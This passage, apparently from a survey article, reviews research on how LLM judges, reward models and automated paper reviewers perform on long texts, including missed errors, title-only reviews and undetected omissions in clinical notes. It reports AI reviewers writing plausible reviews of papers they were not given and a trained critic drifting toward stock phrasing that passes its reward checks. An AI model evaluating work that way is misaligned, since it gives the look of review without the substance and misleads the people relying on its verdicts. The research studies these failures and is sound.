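Raw agreement can also make judges look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on other benchmarks and found that correcting for chance lowered their agreement by 33 to 41 points. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a careless judge would score on the same data.

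References seem to help the most, but nearly all of the gain comes from one dataset, in which the judge decides whether a final answer is correct and the reference is the right answer. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7% on that dataset, but only from about 52% to 54% on the others that have references. A reference can save the judge from having to solve a problem itself, but apparently does little to help it assess the structure or insight of a long report.

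Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal groups by text length and compared the accuracy of the four strongest judges without aids across the groups. Accuracy generally fell with length for the 640 research reports, the scientific surveys and the chains of reasoning. On another set of research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Longer creative texts were no harder to judge, and some judges found them easier. The medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

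Even the declines in accuracy may not be due to length. Each survey topic has four versions. One comes from a simple baseline system and averages about 2,000 tokens, while the other three average 23,000 to 47,000. When Chen and colleagues sort pairs by average length, the shorter half consists mostly of pairs that include the baseline version. If that version is usually the worst, those pairs are easy to judge, and accuracy would fall as length increased even if length itself had no effect.

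In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly software commands and general background, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max, acting as the judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The answer's breadth apparently kept the judge from detecting that it hardly addressed the question. Length made this failure possible, but the judge's tendency to favor thorough-looking work also contributed.

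In the other case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a recent communication method from Anthropic. The 14,000-token answer mostly described a different Anthropic feature with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. A judge that doesn't know the difference would probably make the same mistake with a 500-token answer.

### Marking errors one sentence at a time

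Translation is a fairer test because researchers can give a judge the same translated text in short or long pieces. The errors stay the same, so a perfect judge would mark the same ones either way. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that judges marked far fewer errors when the pieces were longer.

The judges had to list every error in a translation, with its type and severity. Each input was a segment of one or a few sentences, a whole document, or a group of five documents. These averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens respectively, counting both the source and the translation. Even the longest input was a tiny fraction of the judges' context windows.

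Domhan and Zhu noticed that the judges' replies hardly grew with the input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when asked for all the errors in a document, but about 1,000 in total when it judged the same document segment by segment. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of the models' replies were shorter than 516 tokens. A full list of errors is an unusually long reply, so the models may have learned to stop sooner.

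Domhan and Zhu's remedy, focus sentence prompting, keeps the whole document in the prompt but asks for the errors in one sentence at a time. They report how long each of two models took and how many errors it marked per second. The approximate error totals in the table are the product of these two figures. Ranking accuracy is how often a judge puts two translation systems in the same order as human annotators do.

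| Judge and request | One document at a time: errors marked | One document at a time: ranking accuracy | Five documents at a time: errors marked | Five documents at a time: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, all errors at once | 64,000 | 72.1% | 23,000 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence by sentence | 120,000 | 80.6% | 116,000 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all errors at once | 73,000 | 82.0% | 37,000 | 72.6% |
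| DeepSeek-V3, sentence by sentence | 148,000 | 85.0% | 142,000 | 86.6% |

Asked to mark every error in a single request, Qwen marked about 64% fewer when it received five documents instead of one. When it checked one sentence per request, the difference was about 3%. In the five-document tests, the prompt included all five documents with either method, so the longer input can't be the main reason Qwen missed errors when it had to mark them all at once.

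On long inputs, the sentence-by-sentence method produced more marks, and its marks also overlapped more with those of human annotators. The overlap matters because some marks are false alarms, so a higher count alone doesn't make a method better. More marks don't always improve the ranking of translation systems either, since Qwen ranked them equally well with 64,000 marks and with 23,000.

Domhan and Zhu also tried showing the judges examples as long as the text under review, which helped only slightly. Training GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of different lengths worked much better. The trained model marked a more consistent number of errors across lengths and ranked the systems accurately, although it marked fewer errors on short texts than before training. This fits the idea that the untrained models tended to give short replies and that training can change this tendency.

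DeepSeek needed 156 minutes to check the groups of five documents sentence by sentence, compared with 46 minutes for the single requests. The model spends most of the extra time writing out more errors, because software can store the shared document and reuse it for each request. The method also goes through only the sentences of the translation, so if the translator left out a whole sentence, no request covers it. Domhan and Zhu did not test errors that show only across sentences, such as a name translated in two different ways.

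Most older, specialised translation metrics can take only 512 tokens of source and translation combined. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that, because of this limit, their performance was steady for source texts of up to 256 tokens and then declined quickly. A GPT-based judge had its largest lead over them on long texts.

### Length or difficulty

Length itself harms small models. Their accuracy fell when experiments added blank filler around a problem without changing the problem itself. There is less evidence that length harms the strongest models. GPT-4o lost only a few points when 30,000 blank tokens were added, and GPT-5.6 picked the better answer 81% of the time at every length in the re-test. Length could still have caused a small loss that this result doesn't show, because the longer items contain different tasks, which might be easier.

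Longer inputs also overflow the context window and lead to badly formatted answers more often, and these problems explain many of the largest drops in benchmark scores. They are easier to fix than bad judgment, because a larger window prevents overflow and the training by Tang and colleagues fixed many of the invalid answers.

Other judging tasks would be hard at any length. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a source text and two answers to compare. Judges had to consider first whether a refusal to answer was justified, then which answer was more faithful to the source. Completeness mattered only if both were equally faithful, and conciseness only if both were equally complete. The best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly on 55.3% of the 2,000 pairs when the answers were shown in both orders and it had to be right each time. The mistakes about the catalyst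 and Streamable HTTP also look like failures to understand what the question required, which a shorter input would not fix.

Finding every fault takes more work as the text gets longer, even if no single fault becomes harder to spot. If a 2-page text has 4 errors, a 50-page text of the same quality has 100, and the critic has to find and list them all. This is probably the main reason the translation judges marked fewer errors in longer pieces. It also makes a flat score like GPT-5.6's less reassuring for critics, because choosing between two answers takes one verdict however long the input is.

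## Verdicts that follow form more than content

A model can have a whole document in its context and still write a review that would hardly change if the document were different. Reviews of the same kind of work resemble each other, so the model needs only a few clues to write a plausible one. The judge that overrated the long answer about the catalyst may have been responding to such clues.

### Reviews written from a title

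A language model writes by predicting likely text, and much of a typical review is easy to predict. If a title announces a new method for classifying images, reviewers will probably praise its novelty, ask for more datasets and object that the paper ignores how much computation the method needs. An abstract adds the central claim and the main result, which is enough for a fair summary and a paragraph on strengths. Some of these guesses will be correct, because many papers test their method on too few datasets.

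*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three reviewing systems, all running on GPT-4o, by withholding the content of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. When the input was empty, one system, LLM Review, still praised the paper's "novel methodology" and its writing. AgentReview and the reviewing component of AI Scientist detected that there was no paper. But all three produced reviews when they had only a title. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

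| Input | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

On average, a submission with only a title did at least as well as 42% of the complete papers. GPT-4o and three open models from the same period gave the abstract and introduction alone more than 95% of the rating they gave the whole paper. One of the open models, Llama 3.1 70B, rated these shortened papers higher than the complete ones.

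Ye and colleagues conclude that the systems may give similar ratings however complete the paper is. The averages alone don't prove this, because the missing sections could have raised some papers' ratings and lowered others'. But the ratings of complete papers differed very little, with a spread of only about 0.4 points in AgentReview. A system that gives almost every paper about 5.8 isn't using much of what distinguishes one paper from another, whether or not the experiments are included.

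### Why training can favour form

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs the preferred answer is more accurate and better organised, and in the other 10 it is more accurate but worse organised. A model that responds only to organisation gets 90 pairs right. Learning to check facts would help it with at most 10 more, and checking facts is much harder than recognising headings and a confident tone.

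This argument is about what training makes easy, and it doesn't show that any particular model took the shortcut. However, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report scores that change with writing style.

The shortcut is also hard to detect by comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, which is the usual method. The judge in the example agrees with people 90% of the time without checking any facts. To expose the shortcut, researchers have to change what a text claims while keeping its style and structure the same.

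### Measuring content sensitivity

Content sensitivity is the average change in a review or score when someone alters the substance of a text and keeps its form. Let x be the original text, x′ the altered one, and m any measure of the resulting review, such as its score. Then

content sensitivity = average of [m(x′) − m(x)]

If an alteration makes a paper worse, the paper's score should fall. A judge whose scores rise as often as they fall, by one point each time, is unstable even though its average change is zero.

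Reviews can also change for irrelevant reasons, so the measurement needs a baseline. Researchers can make a third version, x°, that differs from the original only in form, and calculate the average of m(x°) − m(x) in the same way. A critic that responds to substance should react more strongly to x′ than to x°.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) makes this comparison for AI reviewers. It treats an empirical paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can mostly check the other links from the paper alone.

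The researchers started with 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-technology conferences, assuming these were mostly sound. GPT-4o-mini extracted the chain from each paper, broke one of its links and edited the relevant passages to match, including tables and captions. It produced up to three damaged versions of each paper.

| Part of the chain | How the edit broke the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
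| Finding | It overstated or reversed the claim | A model that beat certain baselines now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | It added a claim that no result supports | A 5% gain in accuracy acquires "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | It weakened or negated a result that a conclusion relies on | A consistency score in a table falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

This gave 391 damaged versions. Another 540 had only harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small language errors or tables moved to the end. Three language-technology researchers checked 92 of the damaged versions and judged that about 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed, for instance about whether inserting the word "significant" amounted to a false statistical claim.

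Twelve systems then reviewed the originals and both kinds of edited version. Nine were general models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Two more, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, were trained on peer reviews, and the last divided the work among several model instances. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many comments in each review concerned the paper's research logic, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score.

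None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to the damaged papers than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. Before correction for multiple testing, two of the 36 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, about the number expected by chance.

To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original, and for each damaged version it added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. Its reactions to damaged and harmless versions differed by an average of 1.70 standard deviations, based on how much the measures varied after harmless edits. For the real systems, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.13.

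### What a null average can hide

The result rules out strong and frequent reactions to flaws, but not rare ones. With 391 damaged and 540 harmless versions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations, if the comparisons are independent. If a reviewer detected one flaw in ten and lowered its score by one standard deviation each time, its average would fall by 0.1 standard deviations. That is only 1.5 standard errors, so the study would probably find no significant effect. It would almost certainly find one if the reviewer detected one flaw in three.

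Opposite reactions could also cancel out. Many of the edits make a paper sound more impressive, for example by claiming that its method beats all existing models rather than a few. A reviewer that took the new claim at face value might raise its score, while one that compared the claim with the results would lower it. A system that did each half the time would be a bad reviewer, but its average score change could be zero even though every review depended on the altered passage.

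The three measures don't record whether a review mentions the planted flaw. A reviewer that usually makes four comments on research logic could replace one with a comment on the flaw without changing the count. Dycke and Gurevych chose broad measures because a good reviewer may leave out a real flaw if the paper has a bigger problem, such as a lack of novelty. They did not have people review the same papers, so it's unclear how strongly a careful human would have reacted to an edit of a few words.

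Some flaws may also never have reached the models. The researchers removed appendices and cut the end off any paper that was longer than a model handles well. They suspect that Phi-4, which has the smallest context window, lost key content this way when the prompt included the conference's guidelines. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether a model overlooked the relevant passage or failed to recognise the faulty reasoning in it.

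Harmless edits changed the reviews considerably. If the two reviews of a paper are equally long, the reported overlap means that about 73% of the statements in GPT-4o-mini's review of the original had a counterpart in its review of the edited version. For DeepReviewer, it was about 43%. Dycke and Gurevych take this as evidence that the reviewers depend on superficial features. However, DeepReviewer ran with some randomness in its choice of words, so its reviews would have varied even if the paper had stayed the same.

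The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and later models respond to planted errors. GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, and a model that points out a particular flipped sign is unlikely to be guessing. That doesn't fully answer Dycke and Gurevych, who argue that many planted errors test background knowledge. A model can recognise a wrong version of a famous formula without comparing parts of the paper. The test of whether conclusions follow from results is harder to pass this way, and the null result may well still hold for some newer models.

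### Whether reward models use the prompt

The text a reward model scores is usually an answer to a prompt, so its score should depend on both. There is a reason to suspect that it might not. In preference training, the two answers in a pair share a prompt x, and the standard loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here r is the score and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A model could reduce this loss by learning what good answers generally look like, without checking whether they answer the question.

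Current evidence mostly points the other way. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) mainly studies how to select training data with reward models, but it also tests them by keeping the answer fixed and changing the prompt. The test used 519 prompts from a dataset of rated answers, with two answers to each, and six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model scored every answer under its original prompt and under four random others. Further tests used specially written prompts on a subset of the data.

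| Prompt that replaced the original | How often the answer scored highest under its own prompt |
|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88–99% (chance: 20%) |
| One from a different domain | 97–99% |
| One that asks for more than the original | About 90–95% |
| One that asks for only part of the original | 69–79% |

The last row is the weakest, but it may not reflect a mistake. An answer to a whole question also answers part of it, so it can deserve a high score under either prompt. An answer that covers only part of a larger question should lose points, and usually did.

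Some prompts might get high scores whatever answer follows them. To rule this out, the researchers replaced every answer with one stock reply that thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then beat the four random ones only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. So the models were responding to the match between prompt and answer.

The scores also matched people's ratings much less well without the original prompt. On a second dataset, an answer that people rated one standard deviation higher than another answer to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the figure ranged from −0.19 to 0.21, and for half of the models, better answers no longer scored higher.

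Preference training seems to make a model rely somewhat less on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the same pairs of answers in different ways. Copies trained to predict people's ratings lowered an answer's score by about 2.5 standard deviations when it was paired with a random prompt. Copies trained only on which answer people preferred lowered it by about 1.9. The drop was smallest, at 0.7, in copies trained to predict 1 for every preferred answer and 0 for every rejected one. Graded ratings may therefore teach a model more about whether an answer fits its question, although the test's developers tuned some training settings separately for the two main methods.

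Part of the score still comes from the answer alone. In the first dataset, 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts, compared with almost none of the variation in people's ratings. Answers to some questions scored high or low as a group, although people found them about equally helpful. Much of this grouping remained when a generic instruction replaced the original prompts, so something in the answers must produce it. Adjusting for length barely reduced it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same grouping as judges, with and without the original prompts.

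Prompt swapping is a narrower test than editing papers. A model can give a recipe a low score as an answer to a tax law question without checking any of its steps, because the subject is wrong. The six models also lowered their scores for prompts on related tasks, so they use more than the broad subject. But none of the swaps put a false claim into an answer, and every input was shorter than 4,000 tokens. A reward model could pass this test and still miss a wrong figure on page 20 of a report.

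### Training critics to make accurate objections

Training can reward a critic for being right about the paper, as well as for writing what looks like a good review. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PaperCritic* with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Their critic considers only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims.

The critic first learned to imitate good comments by human and AI reviewers on ICLR papers. It then wrote its own reviews, which other models scored. One model checked each comment's premises against the paper and general knowledge of the field. Another judged whether the comment threatened one of the paper's main claims. A comment counted towards precision only if it passed both checks. A third model compared the review with a list of known good criticisms of that paper to measure recall. The reward was the resulting F1 score.

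A review written from a title should do badly under this reward. A false claim of absence has a false premise, so it lowers precision. A generic remark may be true, but it seldom threatens a main claim, and it earns no recall unless it is at least as specific as the criticism on the list. Removing parts of the reward shows how much each one contributed:

| Reward during training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
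|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No check of premises | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Unreliable check of premises | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| No check of importance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| No comparison with known criticisms | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Without the premise check, the critic covered the known criticisms just as well, but only 13% of its comments were both accurate and important. An unreliable check was little better. The critic therefore depended on a second model that could compare comments with the paper. Ryu and colleagues had to train that model specially, because the untrained version's verdicts were almost unrelated to those of GPT-5.4, which they used as the standard.

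The finished critic scored higher than Claude Opus 5 (39.1) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (39.3), though its lead over DeepSeek was within the margin of error. The other two models had good recall but made many more comments that failed one of the checks. GPT-5.4 graded this comparison and had also labelled the training data, which could have favoured the trained critic. But the critic's lead grew to about 11 points when a Gemini model graded instead.

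Some results suggest that the critic's content sensitivity increased, though better comments don't necessarily mean that it did. The training used only machine-learning papers, yet the critic found more planted defects in other kinds of text. It detected 37% of the alterations in a set of legal contracts, up from 15% before training, and identified the main problem in 90% of a set of damaged stories, up from 78%. Training it to imitate good comments had slightly lowered both figures, so the gains came from the reward.

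These tests used only damaged texts, so they don't show whether the critic would have raised the same objections to the intact versions. Precision on the contracts rose only from 13.7% to 14.7%. A critic that simply objected to more clauses could produce the same pattern.

Training also made the reviews more uniform. After the final stage, 72% of the comments contained "can you" and 42% contained "but it is unclear that", though both phrases had almost never appeared before. Comments with these phrases passed the check of premises more often than comments without them. One explanation is that a request for evidence is harder to get wrong than a claim that evidence is missing, so the reward may have taught the critic a safe way to phrase objections. Comments with these phrases can still be substantive, such as one that asked for evidence that a particular kind of altered image lay in the region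 that the paper's argument required.

Other comments were phrased as precise corrections but had no content. In one, the critic objected to an equation in a reinforcement learning paper and proposed a replacement identical to the original.

Running this critic on the papers that Dycke and Gurevych edited would directly measure how much its comments depend on a paper's content. The test should check whether any comment identifies the flaw that the edit introduced, because the number of comments might not change. The critic wrote nearly nine comments per paper on average, and the graders kept only the first eight, so a damaged paper could get as many as a sound one.

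## Failing to notice what has been left out

A critic can have both a text and its source and still fail to notice that the text leaves out a fact. This error is the reverse of claiming that a fact is missing when it is there.

Suppose a conversation between a doctor and a patient establishes three facts:

1. The patient has had a cough for two weeks.
2. The patient is allergic to penicillin.
3. The doctor recommends rest.

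Suppose a conversation with a patient contains three facts, and the written note includes only the first and third. A critic that checks each statement in the note against the conversation will confirm both without needing to read the second fact. It can find the omission only by reading the whole conversation and checking whether each fact appears in the note. If the note had instead added an unsupported claim that the patient smokes, the critic could have searched the conversation for that claim.

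### Missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of this problem. Models received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and were asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens. A simple program can solve the task by comparing the two versions.

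The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3% and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models a reversed test, inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code changes. The models found nearly all the inserted lines in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on missing lines were 56.9% lower on average, which must mean percentage points given the scores. The reversed test probably exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a code change even without the original.

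Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so there is no key at the gap for a query to match. To test this, they put a marker at each gap to indicate a missing line. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores also helped, but less.

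The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. The missing line also has keys in the complete version. The difficulty may be that the model has to compare hundreds of lines, and nothing in the copy shows which comparison matters. Longer poems were indeed harder, and models did worse when fewer lines were missing.

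Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 7.9% and took about 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were rewriting the document in their reasoning to find what was missing.

### Later models

There is little direct evidence on whether later models have closed this gap. In June 2026, the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still listed only the original 14 models. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the task, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but mainly to study text with stray spaces inside words, as a bad PDF conversion might produce. The stray spaces impaired the models more when they searched for missing lines than when they searched for inserted ones. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but not Gemini.

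The same asymmetry appears in a related task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the LongJudgeBench team, asked models to correct answer keys. They had added two wrong entries to some keys and deleted two right ones from others. When the keys were lists of synonyms, Qwen2.5-7B removed 71% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each correct key.

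GPT-5.1 had an easier version, in which the key listed which of 15 words fit a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The model had all 15 words and could have checked each one.

| GPT-5.1's corrections | Wrong entries | Missing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors it corrected | 94% | 64% |
| Correct keys to which it made the same kind of change | 64% | 54% |
| Difference | 30 points | 9 points |

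The 9-point difference is within the margin of error, so Chen and colleagues conclude that they can't distinguish the model's detection of omissions from its false alarms. Subtracting the false alarms probably underestimates how many omissions GPT-5.1 found, because proposing any addition to a correct key is easier than naming the particular word that is missing. Even so, the model was better at removing wrong entries than at finding missing ones, and it altered many keys that needed no change.

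Chen and colleagues also give a reason for the asymmetry that doesn't depend on attention. A reviewer can check whether each entry in a key belongs there, but it has to think of a missing entry before it can check it. Even a reviewer that never misjudges an entry can't confirm that a key is complete until it has considered every possible entry. So if a writer only deletes what reviewers object to, repeated review will remove the entries that don't belong but restore none of the missing ones.

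### Missing facts in clinical notes

Most texts don't copy their source line by line, so finding an omission takes more than matching words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies software that listens to medical consultations and drafts clinical notes. In three audits the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that receives the transcript and the note.

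Fox and colleagues first needed notes that were known to be complete. They couldn't use notes written by clinicians, because all 98 that they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then had one error put into each note, to make 500 pairs of a clean note and a flawed one. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered one in the other 202. The consultations were simulated or written for research and involved no real patients.

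Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed the checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

To compare judges, Fox and colleagues used paired discrimination, which measures how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin:

paired discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

The best design gave the lower score to the note with the omission in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%. Counting each tie as half, its result was about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

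The eight designs in the table differ in what the judge had to check, how it answered, and whether it answered once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model without reasoning, on the 495 pairs that Fox and colleagues kept for evaluation.

| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: additions and alterations | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
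| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
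| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs checked only whether the transcript supported the note, so we would expect them to miss omissions. But the four that also checked for missing information did only slightly better.

Even these figures overstate how well the judges would detect omissions in practice, where a judge receives one note and has no clean version to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives one clean note a 9 and another a 7, and deducts half a point when either lacks a fact. Its paired discrimination is a perfect 1.0. But to catch the first flawed note, it would have to flag every note scoring 8.5 or lower, including the second clean note. Notes differ in many ways that affect their scores, and these differences can easily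 outweigh the deduction for one missing fact.

The last two columns of the table show how the judges did on single notes. The scoring designs flagged notes with omissions about as rarely as clean ones. Two of the yes/no designs caught about 40% of the omissions, but they also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted omissions and factual errors. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of each, so they had no particular trouble with omissions. However, the task was different, and Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes from their own study.

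The asymmetry also appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. With the prompt that asked for one score covering accuracy and completeness, its paired discrimination was 0.961 for additions and alterations and 0.683 for omissions. But it was more useful than the GPT model on single notes, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the improvement.

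### Why rewording and voting did not help

Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it more likely to flag notes in general. In the simplest yes/no design, this instruction raised the share it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3% for notes with omissions and from 8.9% to 31.8% for clean notes.

Composo, the company where Fox and colleagues work, already used a judge whose prompt included the statement that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement lowered detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions helped a little, raising detection to 25.6%, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions. It also wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes with each of the three wordings.

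Asking the judge eight times and combining its answers raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036. Combining answers cancels out random differences between runs, but it can't help much if the judge overlooks the same fact in every run.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the judge's mistakes. Its rewrite of the prompt for the best of the eight designs passed the selection test, but on new notes it raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.004, well within the noise.

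A general instruction to report omissions doesn't tell the judge which facts to look for, and neither does asking it eight times and taking a vote. But the judges had no room to reason. With a large reasoning budget, the score for the plain prompt, which asked about accuracy and completeness, rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of 151 pairs. The failure of rewording and voting may therefore not apply to judges that can reason at length.

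### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy replaces the open question with a series of specific ones. In its fullest version, it works as follows:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript. It does not receive the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remain.
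3. A judge checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model takes a second look at the facts that the judge called absent.
5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the cough example, the penicillin allergy would go on the list in step 1, and step 3 would be to check whether the note mentions it. The judge then has words to search for, as it would when checking an addition.

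The last step matters because a single missing fact barely changes the percentage of listed facts that a note contains. That percentage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions. On the subset of 151 pairs, flagging notes below a threshold percentage caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

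Checking each fact separately also helped more than having the list. When Fox and colleagues put the list into an ordinary judge's prompt and asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Adding a large reasoning budget raised it to 0.699. With a separate verdict on each fact, the procedure reached 0.786 without the grading and the second look.

GEPA had found a second version of the remedy in an early search. It is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each and then give a score. Without reasoning, it was no better than the other prompts because the judge had no room to carry out the instructions. With a large reasoning budget, the judge gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues treated any lower score as a flag. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority result.

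| Result on the evaluation notes | Separate checks | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

If 300 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, at these rates the separate checks would flag 74 of them, along with 19 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 111 of them and 43 complete notes. Both versions would miss well over half of the 300. The single prompt finds more omissions, but the user has to search the transcript for what is missing.

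The evidence is stronger for the separate checks than for the single prompt. When both had a large reasoning budget, the plain prompt and the single prompt had almost the same paired discrimination (0.670 and 0.669). Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes a perfect 10. With Gemini as the judge, it often did, and treating any score below 10 as a flag caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. A better judge with some room to reason may therefore get much of the benefit without being told to list the facts.

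The separate checks may have done well because they resemble how Fox and colleagues built the test, which also began with a list of facts. But a cruder fact-checking method with different prompts reached 0.801 on the same 151 pairs, so similar prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Composo also has an interest in the result because it sells evaluation software.

Neither version's thresholds worked on notes from three commercial products. The separate checks flagged 51.7% of the 87 notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed, since real notes lack more facts than the repaired ones. With a lower threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with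 a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. When the separate checks flagged a note with a verified omission, they identified the right fact about three-quarters of the time, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

Searching for omissions in this way can make a judge worse at finding additions. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of facts they contained, paired discrimination for added or altered content fell to 0.661, because an invented symptom doesn't lower that share. The single prompt reached 0.978 on the same kinds of error. A full review therefore needs to look for the source's facts in the note and for the note's claims in the source.

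### Facts that appear twice

Both versions fail when the note drops a fact from one place but states it in another. For example, a note may omit a tender abdomen from the examination section but mention it in the assessment. A judge that checks whether the note contains the fact will correctly answer that it does.

The evaluation set had 57 omissions of this kind. The separate checks flagged none, and the single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about how often it flagged clean notes.

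These may not be failures, since someone who reads the whole note will still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, and a doctor who goes straight to the examination section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would require the list to include the section where each fact belongs.

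### When the list is incomplete

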